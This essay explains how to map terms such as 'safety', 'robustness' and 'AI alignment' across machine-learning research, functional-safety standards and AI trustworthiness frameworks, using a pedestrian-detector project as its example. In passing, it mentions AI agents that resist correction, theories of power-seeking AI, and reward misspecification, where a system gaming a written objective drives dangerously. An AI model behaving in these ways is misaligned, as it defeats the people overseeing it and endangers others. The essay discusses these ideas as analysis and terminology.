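# Mapping the terms of AI safety, safety engineering and trustworthiness standards into a shared ontology

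## Terms, concepts and the communities that define them

Terminology mapping means stating how the concepts in one vocabulary relate to those in another. AI safety needs it because several professions now work on the same systems and share most of their words, but mean different things by them. For example, a machine-learning researcher, a safety engineer and a writer of AI standards could all agree with the sentence "The pedestrian detector is robust and safe" in a project report on an automated vehicle, but each would take it to mean something different.

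The researcher will probably read the claim that a pedestrian detector is robust and safe as a statement about a trained model. "Robust" means that the model still performs well on images that differ from its training images but resemble them. This is roughly the sense in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a University of York method for arguing that a learned component is safe enough to use. "Safe" may add little beyond a low rate of missed pedestrians. The safety engineer will want to know which vehicle uses the detector and on which roads, because the detector can contribute to an injury only as part of a larger system, such as a car that brakes too late or for no reason. For the engineer, the claim means that the risk left in the whole braking system is acceptable under stated driving conditions. AMLAS supports the engineer's view that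 safety generally can't be measured directly in a model, so engineers have to translate it into things they can count, such as pedestrians found in a test set.

The standards writer may connect the sentence with "technical robustness and safety", a single requirement in a checklist from the European Commission's expert group on AI. Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) tried out the checklist in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*. The requirement has 21 numbered questions, on topics including attacks, general safety, accuracy and fallback plans. On this reading, the sentence means that the company has good answers to these questions.

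SMIRK, the system that Borg and colleagues assessed, is an open-source prototype that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. A neural network checks the camera image for a person only when the radar predicts a collision less than four seconds away. Participants in the project's hazard workshop concluded that the main hazards came from braking for a pedestrian who is not there, because a driver can still brake when the system misses someone, whereas sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. Someone who works on detection would expect missed pedestrians to be the more dangerous error. The workshop's ranking relies heavily on the driver, so it would presumably reverse in a driverless vehicle, even with the same detector and test scores.

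Suppose a team building such a detector for an automated vehicle has to merge two glossaries, one from its machine-learning engineers and one from its safety engineers. Before the team compares definitions, it helps to know who wrote them and what the writers were trying to prevent.

### The communities and their documents

AI safety research grew out of the worry that AI systems would do things their designers did not intend, including causing catastrophes as severe as human extinction. Researchers disagree about how much of the field is about catastrophe. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers, selected from nearly 2,800 candidates found by searching two citation databases in November 2023 and following references from 11 influential papers. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, which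 includes work on agents that resist correction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older engineering practice.

That conclusion depends partly on which sources the review covered. By its own account, it excludes the online forums where some communities do most of their arguing, and it covers preprints and company research only patchily. It is also three years old. The search method further limits its use for mapping terms, because it selected papers by the strings "safe", "robust" and "align", whatever concepts those words referred to.

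In AI safety, authors define terms in the papers where they need them, and AI companies do the same in reports on their own models. No committee sets the definitions. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) found that some AI researchers use "safety" to mean preventing accidents, while others use it to mean AI alignment, which is making a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value.

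Safety engineers, whose profession exists to keep machinery, vehicles and industrial plant from hurting people, settle their vocabulary in standards written by committees. A practical reason is that a standard gives a company's engineers and the independent assessors who check their work a common vocabulary, as *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund et al., 2018) points out.

The parent document is IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on functional safety. *What is IEC 61508?* describes functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on a safety-related system working correctly. The definitions for all seven parts are in Part 4, whose current edition is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). Part 1 is about to change. Voting on IEC's third edition (2026) closed on 13 November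 2026, and its scope now mentions artificial intelligence as a class of software technology. The accompanying requirements cover only hazard and risk analysis, with pointers to guidance elsewhere.

Carmakers use an adaptation of IEC 61508 called ISO 26262. Its vocabulary part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), has more than 180 numbered entries, and the definitions refer to one another by number. For example, the entry for the standard's integrity levels depends on the entries for "item", "element", "safety measure" and "unreasonable risk". Anyone who copies a definition into a shared glossary has to copy the definitions it depends on too, or lose part of its meaning.

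ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction. This fits a learned detector badly. If the network misses a crouching pedestrian because its training images contained none, nothing has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense; every part works as its builders made it. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, note that a vehicle system can meet the functional-safety standard and still be hazardous for this kind of reason. ISO 21448 fills the gap under the name "safety of the intended functionality". BSI's *Safety of the intended functionality* (2023), an entry in a British vocabulary, describes it as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies or from reasonably foreseeable misuse. (The entry cites the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448, although the full standard came out in 2022. Vocabularies go stale in small ways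 like this all the time.)

Trustworthiness standards, frameworks and laws cover a wider set of harms, including discrimination, loss of privacy, decisions that nobody can explain or contest, and injury. The European Commission's group of 52 experts from universities, industry and civil society listed seven requirements, ranging from human oversight to the well-being of society and the environment. One of the seven covers both robustness and safety. The main international vocabulary for trustworthiness is ISO/IEC 22989, which ISO (2022) intends for use in developing other standards and in communication among interested parties. *Information technology* (2025), from the German standards body DIN, describes a draft amendment to the vocabulary that adds terms for generative AI, and DIN lists a further amendment begun in October 2025.

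Most teams will eventually encounter two other documents from this community, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the EU AI Act. The NIST framework is voluntary guidance, so an organisation can adopt, adapt or ignore its terms. The EU AI Act is law, so an engineer who dislikes a definition in its Article 3 can only record how the company's own concept differs.

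Policy writers also borrow terms without adopting their definitions. In *The terminology of AI regulation*, Coleman, Baldridge and Demanuele observe that neither the research literature nor regulation defines "AI safety" consistently. Their example is the US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, which used the phrase to cover harms ranging from intellectual-property violations to chemical and nuclear threats.

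Security engineering is a fourth source of terms, and it is easy to overlook because its terms appear within the other vocabularies. Security engineers defend systems against deliberate attack. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintentional failures to safety and deliberate attacks to security, but also notes that the *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety matter. The engineering standards keep the two separate. ISO 21448 excludes attacks, and IEC refers readers to separate security standards for most matters concerning them. The meaning of "AI security" is no more stable than that of "AI safety". According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), it can mean protecting AI systems from cyber threats or the national-security implications of advanced AI. That research agenda ranks a standard taxonomy ninth for cost-effectiveness among its priorities.

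### Where terms and concepts come apart

Terminologists distinguish terms from concepts, which most engineers don't need to do until they merge two glossaries. ISO's *Terminology work and terminology science* (2019) defines a concept as a "unit of knowledge created by a unique combination of characteristics". A term is the word or phrase that names the concept. The document puts terms in double quotation marks and concepts in single ones, a convention worth copying in a working spreadsheet. ISO reviewed the document in 2025 and confirmed it as current. It also includes a warning about the word "concept", which means something very different in industrial automation and in marketing.

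One term can name several concepts. According to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), machine-learning authors treat "robustness" separately from a model's performance on new data, while engineers of conventional airborne software treat a lack of robustness as an inadequacy in the requirements. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) argues for separating them in Chinese technical writing.

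Several terms can also name one concept. When the detector reports nobody but somebody is there, the machine-learning half of the detector team calls it a "false negative" and the safety half calls it a "missed detection". Similarly, terminologists call the relation between 'vehicle' and 'car' a "generic relation", while programmers call it an "is-a relation".

Using one term for two concepts is more dangerous than using two terms for one concept. Engineers who hear an unfamiliar term will usually ask what it means in the first meeting, but they have no reason to ask about a term they already use. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* describes a version of this problem in safety arguments, where reviewers are meant to raise defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument. When a term blurs two concepts, the reasons for doubt remain, but reviewers become less likely to raise them.

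### Glossary, taxonomy, ontology

Merging the two lists can produce several kinds of result, which differ in how much they commit the team to. Three entries from the detector project serve as examples. A *detection error* is an output that does not match what is in front of the vehicle. A *missed detection* is a failure to report a pedestrian who is present. A *ghost detection* is a report of a pedestrian when there is none.

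These entries, each giving a term and its definition, form a glossary. (TermCoord, the European Parliament's terminology unit, also records a narrower sense of the word, a list of terms with their equivalents in one or more languages.) A reader can look up any of the three terms, but the entries don't have to show how the concepts relate.

A taxonomy arranges concepts from broader to narrower. Here, missed detection and ghost detection are kinds of detection error. Under ISO's test for this relation, the narrower concept must have every characteristic of the broader one plus at least one more that sets it apart. The test is useful in disputes because anyone who wants to file one concept under another has to name the extra characteristic.

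An ontology is a formal model that software can process. It adds other kinds of relations, along with rules about them. The team might state that each detection error belongs to exactly one detector and one image, that the detector is part of the braking system, that a ghost detection can cause unnecessary braking, and that no error is both a miss and a ghost detection. A reasoner, which is software that draws logical conclusions from an ontology and reports contradictions, will then flag any error in the test log labelled as both.

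To write that last rule, the team has to decide whether it is labelling errors or images, a choice the glossary did not require. Detectors mark a pedestrian by drawing a box. If the box is too far to one side, the usual scoring counts one miss and one false detection in the same image. The rule therefore holds for individual errors but not for images.

The word "broader" is also ambiguous. ISO uses it for both kinds and parts, so "tree" is broader than "root", although a root is not a kind of tree. If someone files "detector" under "braking system" because it is a part of one, software that reads the whole hierarchy as a hierarchy of kinds will conclude that every detector is a braking system. It will then apply to the detector whatever engineers have established about braking systems, including that they are acceptably safe. The sentence from the project report will come out true only because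 the software treated a part as a kind.

The World Wide Web Consortium publishes standards for storing such models in a form that different programs can read. RDF, the Resource Description Framework, breaks information into three-part statements ("the detector", "is part of", "the braking system"). It identifies things and relations with web identifiers, so two organisations can pool their statements without confusing one group's 'safety' with another's. OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is for stating rules about which classes exclude each other, what every member of a class must have, and which statements follow from others. ISO gives OWL as its example of a formal language, meaning a language whose rules people establish before anyone uses it.

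SKOS, the Simple Knowledge Organization System, is for less formal material such as glossaries, thesauri and taxonomies. An editor can give a concept the preferred label "missed detection", list "false negative" as an alternative label, attach a definition and place the concept under a broader one, without specifying whether it is a kind of the broader concept or a part of it. SKOS also has relations for linking concepts across vocabularies. It is probably enough for a team that only wants people to look up terms. If the team also wants software to catch contradictions, it needs OWL and has to make decisions like the one about the misplaced box.

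### "Mapping" and "alignment"

People who study mappings have the same trouble with their own terms. Ontology Matching's *Terminology*, the glossary from Jérôme Euzenat and Pavel Shvaiko's textbook on the subject, begins by acknowledging that authors in the field, including Euzenat and Shvaiko, use different terms for similar concepts and sometimes one term for different concepts. Its example is "mapping", which names both an action and its result.

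To fix this, they define the terms narrowly. A *correspondence* is a relation between an entity in one ontology and an entity in another. An *alignment* is a set of correspondences, named by analogy with the alignment of molecular sequences. A *mapping* is a directed alignment in which each entity of the source ontology appears at most once.

Other writers use these terms differently. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), NIST's guide to mapping cybersecurity and privacy documents, uses "concept mapping" for an indication that one concept relates to another. Euzenat and Shvaiko would call this single pair a correspondence. Scarfone and colleagues also note that "mapping" and "crosswalk" are widely used without consistent definitions. In their own usage, a crosswalk records that two concepts are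 related but not how. A consultant who promises the detector team forty mappings could therefore deliver either forty pairs of terms or forty complete tables and be within accepted usage.

"Alignment" is more confusing, because ontology research and AI safety use it differently. In AI it concerns a system's goals and behaviour, and *AI Security Priorities* notes that it may refer to one particular user or to the values of society at large. A file called "alignment of safety terms" could hold a table of correspondences or a list of vocabulary about AI goals. The detector team can avoid most of this confusion by calling one stated relation a "correspondence" and the whole set a "mapping", using "mapping" only for the result and not for the work of producing it, and writing "AI alignment" in full every time.

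## Stating the purpose and collecting the definitions

The detector team could now put its two glossaries side by side and start matching entries. Both define "pedestrian", but differently. For the machine-learning engineers, a pedestrian is anyone the labellers of the training images drew a box around. The safety engineers took their entry from a hazard analysis, so it also covers where people are likely to cross. Whether the two entries match depends on the purpose of the comparison. An engineer can treat them as the same when counting labelled images, but not when checking that the vehicle can cope with everybody who might step into the road.

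The scope of "pedestrian" has mattered in practice. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) covers a March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test vehicle fitted with Uber's driving system killed a woman crossing a road outside a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) reported the board's finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The radar detected the woman about 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software first classified her as a vehicle, then changed its classification several times and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. A better glossary would not have fixed the software, but it might have led someone to ask which people the design left out.

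People often make mappings without asking what they are for. Scarfone and colleagues describe the usual instruction as "map A to B", with no record of the purpose, scope or audience. Users then have to guess what each link means, and still have to read both documents to find out. They may also understand the concepts differently from the experts who made the links.

### The five assumptions

NIST recommends writing down five assumptions before comparing anything: who will use the mapping, why they need it, which types of concept it covers, which direction it runs, and how exhaustive it will be.

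To fill these in, the detector team has to say what its engineers do with the two glossaries. The safety engineers write requirements for the vehicle, which someone has to turn into requirements that the machine-learning engineers can test on the detector. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for perception in automated driving, cites an example in which the vehicle must stop if a pedestrian is crossing, so the detector must place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their actual position. *The missing link* treats the example as compelling but finds no general method in it for deriving the detector requirement from the vehicle requirement. Engineers therefore have to work out each case in conversation, and the vocabulary matters in those conversations.

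| Assumption | The detector team's entry |
|---|---|
| Users | Machine-learning engineers who write test reports, safety engineers who review them, and a script that reads the test log |
| Reason | To see which test results bear on which safety requirements and hazards |
| Types of concept | Error types and performance measures from the machine-learning glossary; hazards and detector requirements from the safety glossary |
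| Direction | From the machine-learning glossary to the safety glossary |
| Exhaustiveness | Only the strongest direct relations |

Choosing which types of concept to map takes the most thought, because most glossaries mix several. Scarfone and colleagues advise choosing the type from each source that suits the use, and making a second mapping instead of putting everything into one. They also warn against too much detail. If a document has 10 high-level concepts, 100 below them and 1,000 at the bottom, mapping all 1,000 may take too long and give users more detail than they want. The two sources may also describe different layers of a system. Here one glossary covers a component and the other a whole vehicle, so the team shouldn't expect many exact equivalents.

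Scarfone and colleagues think a mapping's direction is often too obvious to need recording, but it is worth recording for the detector. An engineer who starts from a missed pedestrian can look up the possible consequences in the safety glossary, while one who starts from late braking also has to consider worn brakes as a cause, which no machine-learning glossary covers.

The set of terms worth defining first may be small. Borg and colleagues set only two machine-learning safety requirements for the pedestrian recogniser in SMIRK, the open-source braking system. It must perform satisfactorily in normal use, and it must reject input that doesn't resemble its training data, so that the car doesn't brake unnecessarily. Terms that don't help anyone write or test requirements like these can be added later.

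In NIST's guide, Scarfone and colleagues suggest condensing the assumptions into a sentence. The team's sentence might read, "Safety engineers need to know which error types and performance measures in the machine-learning glossary bear on which hazards and requirements in the safety glossary." Scarfone and colleagues expect the method to work outside cybersecurity and privacy too, but they report no test of whether teams that record their assumptions make better mappings. Filling in five rows takes so little effort, though, that a team hardly needs such a test before doing it.

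A sentence like this is still too vague to test a finished product against. Ontology builders use *competency questions* for that. These are questions that the product must be able to answer, and the builders write them before they start. The detector team could choose three:

1. Which hazards can a false negative in the test log lead to?
2. Which measure in the machine-learning glossary shows whether the detector places pedestrians within 50 centimetres?
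3. Which people count as pedestrians in one glossary but not in the other?

Each question should be one that the product could fail to answer. If nobody can answer the one about 50 centimetres, either the mapping lacks a link or the project lacks a measurement, and the team would want to know which. An entry that doesn't help to answer any of the questions probably doesn't belong in the mapping. Some questions should be about gaps. A good model is "Which parts of a second standard does the first fail to address?", which Scarfone and colleagues list among the things organisations struggle to find out.

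### Choosing what to build

A glossary is enough for the question about who counts as a pedestrian, if it keeps both senses and labels each with the group that uses it. A lexicon from the US military's Chief Digital and AI Office does this for several terms. Under "benchmark" it lists four senses: a way of comparing models, a public dataset, the best performance so far on a task, and a public competition. This kind of glossary is the easiest product to make, and nobody has to give up a definition. It suits newcomers and teams whose main problem is that people use the same word in different senses.

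NIST's glossary of trustworthy AI works on the same principle at a larger scale. In *The Language of Trustworthy AI*, Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) describe how they built it. They began in early 2022, had defined about 150 terms by May and had a list of about 500 by the autumn. After early feedback, they allowed up to five definitions per term and added columns for legal definitions, synonyms, related terms and notes. They looked first in existing glossaries, such as those in ISO standards and government reports, then in scholarly papers, technical books and software documentation. They filled the gaps from general web sources and textbooks. The glossary has 511 terms with at least one definition, 218 of them with at least two, and a bibliography of 379 citations. Its stated goal is "not to declare one specific meaning" but to make people aware of the meanings in use.

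The other 293 terms each have a single definition, possibly because the search found no others, so this doesn't show that everyone agrees on them. When Atherton and colleagues found no written definition for a term, they sometimes used the definition of a similar term, so anyone who borrows from the glossary should follow the citation back to the original. In July 2026, NIST's *Glossary* page still described the glossary as a beta version in a spreadsheet, with a final release to come "at a later date" and work continuing on how to show the relationships between terms. Until that work is done, the glossary is a good source of definitions but can't serve as a mapping between terms.

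To answer the question about 50 centimetres, we need to know how an entry in one list bears on an entry in the other. That requires links between the two vocabularies, which a list of senses doesn't provide. Scarfone and colleagues work by making such links. They leave each source as it is, record relations between the concepts it already defines in one of several set styles, and hope that the links will eventually add up to a single system. The great advantage is that the team needs nobody's permission to link to the EU AI Act or an ISO standard, which it can't edit.

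Linking every pair of *n* vocabularies takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 mappings, so two vocabularies need one mapping and five need ten. If the team links each vocabulary to one shared ontology instead, five vocabularies need only five mappings. An ontology also suits the question about false negatives, at least if the team wants to answer it for thousands of logged errors, because an automated reasoner can work through the whole log.

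The drawback is that people have to agree on one structure. The *Best Practices Guide for IT Vocabulary* (2015) from ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee that oversees information-technology standards, compares the problem to classifying animals. One biologist can group them by descent and another by form, and both systems are valid but may be incompatible. Good definitions don't remove this difficulty. ISO's *Terminology work* (2022), the standard on how to compile a terminology, aims at clear communication between people. It notes that such work can support knowledge modelling, but it doesn't cover the modelling itself.

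Links are the sensible default for the detector team because there are only two glossaries, and both have owners who use them every day. A small shared ontology is worth the effort of reaching agreement where software has to read the test log, so it would cover detection errors, braking events and the hazards they lead to.

### A form for comparing definitions

All three products start from a collection of definitions that somebody has compared. The comparison often goes wrong. According to the JTC 1 guide, committee members frequently argue about a term, each convinced that the meaning they know is the only one, when they should be explaining which concept they have in mind. The guide's advice is "concept first, term second".

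Terminology science offers a way to do this. In the ISO vocabulary that defines "concept", a definition describes a concept and differentiates it from related ones. The preferred kind, an *intensional definition*, names the broader concept and then the *delimiting characteristics* that set this concept apart. For example, an optical mouse is a computer mouse that detects movement with light sensors. The broader concept is "computer mouse", and the light sensors distinguish an optical mouse from a mechanical one, which uses rollers and a ball.

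ISO also groups characteristics into types. 'Having a cable' and 'using wireless technology' both belong to the type 'computer connection'. Types make definitions comparable, because anyone can ask of two mice how each connects, even if the definition of one says nothing about it. ISO leaves the choice of types to whoever does the analysis. For words such as "safe", "robust" and "reliable", which name properties that somebody has to judge, five questions cover most of the differences:

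- What bears the property?
- Under what conditions?
- What counts as success?
- Who judges?
- On what evidence?

If two definitions differ on one of these questions, the team has found a candidate delimiting characteristic. If a definition doesn't address a question, the team should write "not stated", because filling the gap from experience would bring back the unrecorded assumptions that Scarfone and colleagues warn about.

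The undisputed term "recall" is a useful first test of the form. Machine-learning engineers use the word for the share of pedestrians present that a detector finds. If *TP* is the number it finds and *FN* the number it misses, recall is *TP*/(*TP* + *FN*). Suppose the team's glossary defines recall as "the proportion of pedestrians present that the detector reports", and a test report supplies the details.

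| Question | Glossary entry | Test report |
|---|---|---|
| What bears the property? | The detector | One version of the trained model, at a fixed confidence threshold |
| Under what conditions? | Not stated | Daylight images of city streets |
| What counts as success? | Reporting a pedestrian who is present | The overlap between the reported box and the labelled box is at least half of their combined area |
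| Who judges? | Not stated | The labellers, and a script that compares the boxes |
| On what evidence? | A proportion, from unstated data | 9,600 of 10,000 labelled pedestrians found, so 96% |

Even here, two of the glossary's answers are blank and two are incomplete. The row on success also answers one of the competency questions. Recall measured by how closely boxes match in the image can't show that the detector places pedestrians within 50 centimetres, because a box can match the labelled one closely while the detector misjudges the distance to the person by several metres. The team needs a measure of position error, and if the machine-learning glossary has none, mapping its terms won't supply one.

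The form works less well for terms that name a kind of thing, such as "pedestrian", which has no success conditions. For such terms it is better to compare which objects each definition covers, a set that ISO calls the concept's *extension*. The JTC 1 guide illustrates this with the planets. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet in the Solar System must orbit the Sun, have enough mass to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails only the last condition, so it became a 'dwarf planet' instead of a 'planet'.

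The detector team can do the same with a list of awkward cases: a person crossing between parked cars, a wheelchair user, someone pushing a bicycle, a police officer directing traffic, a life-size figure on a poster. Each half of the team marks whether each case counts as a pedestrian. The team can then use the cases on which the halves differ to decide who counts, probably faster than by debating the wording.

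The guide also recommends a substitution test, which checks whether a definition can replace its term in a real sentence without changing the meaning. Defining "pedestrian" as "anyone the labellers drew a box around" fails the test in the requirement to stop for a crossing pedestrian, because nobody labels the people on a real road.

### What to record with each definition

Before writing a definition, the team should look for an established one. JTC 1 tells its committees to consult ISO's online browsing platform, IEC's Electropedia and the IEC glossary first, because a slightly different definition of a well-established term causes confusion. For each definition, the team needs to record the exact wording, the source and clause number, the edition and its date, the notes and examples, the scope, and the date someone last checked the entry.

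Notes are easy to drop because they look like commentary. AMLAS, the York guidance on assuring learned components, includes an example requirement that the detector identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, from 50 metres away. According to the accompanying notes, engineers should take account of any backup components, which may reduce what they have to show for the learned one, and of any human who oversees the system. Someone who copies only the requirement could easily apply it unchanged to a vehicle with no backup or driver.

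A definition's scope is just as easy to lose when it appears in an opening phrase. The Chief Digital and AI Office's lexicon defines "agent" in the context of AI generally as a program acting on behalf of a person or organisation, but in the context of reinforcement learning as a name for the model. Without those phrases, the definitions seem to contradict each other. Each sense also needs its own source. The lexicon's entry for "active learning" lists three senses and then three sources, without stating which source goes with which sense. Atherton and colleagues avoided this by attaching a citation tag to every definition.

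Small changes of wording need a record too. ISO's 2019 vocabulary requires an intensional definition to state the "generic concept", meaning the broader kind. The 2022 standard, written by the same subcommittee, keeps the definition but replaces that term with "superordinate concept", which also covers wholes with parts. Only the later wording therefore allows an intensional definition to begin "a part of an automobile that...". A reader can spot the change because the entry's source line gives the original clause, marks the text as "modified" and lists what changed. The team should use the same format whenever it edits a borrowed definition.

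Superseded editions are harder to spot because an old document can still look official. The JTC 1 guide relies on terminology standards from 2000 and 2009, and committees were still circulating it in 2021, two years after ISO replaced the 2000 standard. The guide defines a terminology as a set of designations, such as terms and symbols, but ISO's 2019 vocabulary defines it as a set of designations and concepts, so a bare list of words no longer qualifies. ISO's online catalogue shows which edition of a standard is current. For the standard on compiling terminologies, it lists the fourth edition, from 2022.

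A definition that depends on an undated reference to another standard can change without any revision to the document it appears in. Under ISO's rules, an undated reference points to the latest edition, including any amendments, while a dated reference points only to the edition cited. For entries that rely on undated references, the date of the last check is the only sign that the definition needs checking again.

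## Safety, security, risk and AI alignment

The detector team will probably argue most about the entry for "safe". Both glossaries define it in terms of preventing something bad, so the team could easily merge the two entries without noticing how much they differ.

### Definitions of safety

Safety engineers define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The definition comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for standards writers that engineers usually call Guide 51. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A risk is tolerable if people accept it "in a given context based on the current values of society".

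A product that is safe in this sense can still hurt people. The guide warns that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, and it advises writers to name the objective instead, as in "slip resistant floor-covering" for "safe floor-covering". Under this advice, the detector team would replace "safe detector" with a statement of what the detector has to achieve. The tolerable level of risk can also change. ISO/IEC wants committees to review it when new technology or knowledge makes a further reduction in risk affordable, so an unchanged braking system could stop counting as safe because a better sensor has become cheap.

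Engineering definitions of safety differ slightly. Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, defines it as freedom from unacceptable risk "to the outside" from the units under consideration. The software vendor Squoring quotes a systems and software vocabulary that defines safety as the expectation that a system won't endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". Unlike freedom from unacceptable risk, an expectation is held by people and is not a property of the system.

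AI researchers use the word "safety" in several other ways. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) collected examples. An influential 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues is about accidents, meaning "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from poor design. A 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues is about the catastrophic risk that sufficiently advanced systems might threaten humanity's survival or permanently disempower it. Others mean AI alignment, as Khlaaf found. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference with more than 100 participants, defines AI alignment as making AI meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values". Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who are philosophers, prefer the broadest view, in which research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment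 of AI, including bias and loss of privacy.

The comparison form shows how little these definitions have in common.

| Question | ISO/IEC's Guide 51 | Preventing accidents | AI alignment | Preventing catastrophe | Preventing all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What bears the property? | A product, process, service or system | A real-world AI system | An AI system | A sufficiently advanced AI system | A research project |
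| Under what conditions? | Intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, over the whole life cycle | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Development and deployment of AI |
| What counts as success? | No risk above the tolerable level | No harmful behaviour that results from poor design | Behaviour, goals and values match what people intend | Humanity survives and keeps control of its future | The project aims to prevent or reduce harm |
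| Who judges? | Society sets the tolerable level; a committee or manufacturer assesses the risk | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| On what evidence? | A risk assessment that covers each hazard | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, in the last column, applies to research projects, unlike the other definitions, so nobody can use it to determine whether a pedestrian detector is safe. A shared glossary needs two entries for "AI safety" because the term names both a field of research and a property of systems, and the difference is easy to overlook.

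Some of the blanks are unfair to the AI researchers, who wrote single sentences in papers, whereas Guide 51 is a whole document on dealing with safety. The blanks about conditions still matter. Khlaaf argues that nobody can properly assess a general-purpose model without an *operational design domain*, a description of the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Engineers of automated vehicles already write these descriptions, because a vehicle that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model. A glossary could support this by always listing "safe" with a field for conditions.

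*The Singapore Consensus* notes that different authors use definitions that aren't equivalent, and it presents its glossary only as a record of its own usage. The glossary has no entry for "safe", but the introduction explains the word as "trustworthy, reliable, and secure". Policy documents usually do the reverse and list safety as one part of trustworthiness, so a mapping that relied on both could end up defining safety and trustworthiness in terms of each other.

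People also don't always follow the definitions they give. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the *manifest* concept, which people think they are applying, from the *operative* concept, which guides how they use the term. They argue that many AI safety researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, but treat work on bias or misinformation as marginal. Wikipedia's article on AI safety opens with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then describes existential risk as the field's particular concern. A glossary captures only the manifest concept, so it helps to record two or three examples of actual use next to each definition.

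### AI alignment as a system requirement

Heidy Khlaaf's paper contains the best-known argument against using "safety" to mean AI alignment. She wrote it in 2023 for the security firm Trail of Bits and posted it as a preprint in 2026. The paper's examples are models such as GPT-3, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

In engineering, a *system requirement* is a statement of what a system must do to satisfy the intent or needs of its stakeholders. Because intentions and needs are human values, Khlaaf concludes that AI alignment is one type of system requirement. Safety engineers instead assume that the system meets its specification, ask what harm it could still do, and add functions that make the harm rarer or less severe. A developer who equates safety with the system doing what was intended can therefore skip this work and still call the product safe.

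Khlaaf illustrates the difference with two requirements for an automated vehicle. The system requirement is that the vehicle must get into the lane it needs for a turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force anyone else travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

The vehicle can meet one of these requirements while breaking the other. Suppose it moves into the correct lane at a steady 10 metres per second while a car approaches from behind at 15. To avoid a collision, the car behind must slow by 5 metres per second before it closes the gap. If it brakes evenly and at once, it needs a deceleration of 5² divided by twice the gap. For a gap of 10 metres, that is 1.25 metres per second squared, which is acceptable. For a gap of 5 metres, it is 2.5, which is too high, so changing lanes meets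 the system requirement but breaks the safety requirement. If the vehicle stays where it is and misses the turn, it meets the safety requirement but breaks the system requirement.

People can intend a system to avoid harm. The developers of an automated vehicle presumably don't want it to endanger the driver behind, so a vehicle that cuts in too closely isn't doing what they intend. Khlaaf argues that risk assessment and extra oversight are still necessary, however good the intentions, because complex systems that meet well-meant specifications still cause harm that nobody had explored.

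Whether this answer is enough depends on what "intend" covers. If it covers only what the developers had in mind, Khlaaf is right, because they may never have thought about the driver behind. If it also covers avoiding anything people would object to once they thought of it, a fully aligned vehicle wouldn't cut in, and AI alignment becomes much like safety, provided that "people" includes other road users as well as customers. But then nobody can tell whether the vehicle is aligned without looking for hazards, which is the work Khlaaf accuses developers of skipping. Her argument is therefore stronger as a point about evidence than about definitions.

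Khlaaf's argument is weaker where it treats a system's intent and its specification as nearly the same thing, because many AI alignment researchers study the gap between them. In *reward misspecification*, a system pursues the objective its designers wrote down and does something they didn't want. A vehicle rewarded only for short journey times could meet its objective perfectly by driving dangerously. AI alignment is a match between a system and what people want, which a written requirement may capture badly. The detector team could keep most of Khlaaf's point by recording the demand for AI alignment as a requirement and AI alignment itself as a property.

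Neither safety nor alignment includes the other, though. A delivery robot that pursues the wrong goal may be safe if it is light, padded and limited to walking pace, and a vehicle that does exactly what its owner wants may be dangerous to everyone else. A taxonomy therefore shouldn't file either concept under the other. Khlaaf also thinks that AI alignment shouldn't count as a subset of safety.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to a different part of this outlook, the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. They include an earlier paper by Khlaaf and colleagues among the works that connect the two fields. They argue that the idea has to mean more than that both fields aim to reduce harm, so it must mean that AI safety research uses the distinctive methods of safety engineering. That would exclude work that most people in the field consider central, such as theoretical arguments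 about whether intelligent agents would seek power, philosophical work on AI alignment, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them. They add that traditional safety engineering has no counterpart to harm from autonomous AI agents.

This is a good argument against a narrow definition of the field, but it doesn't refute Khlaaf's claim that an aligned system can be unsafe. A theory of power-seeking can be AI safety research even if that claim is true. The two papers would conflict only if Khlaaf held that safety engineers' methods are the only legitimate ones. Her 2023 paper makes the more modest argument that people who borrow those methods should use them properly.

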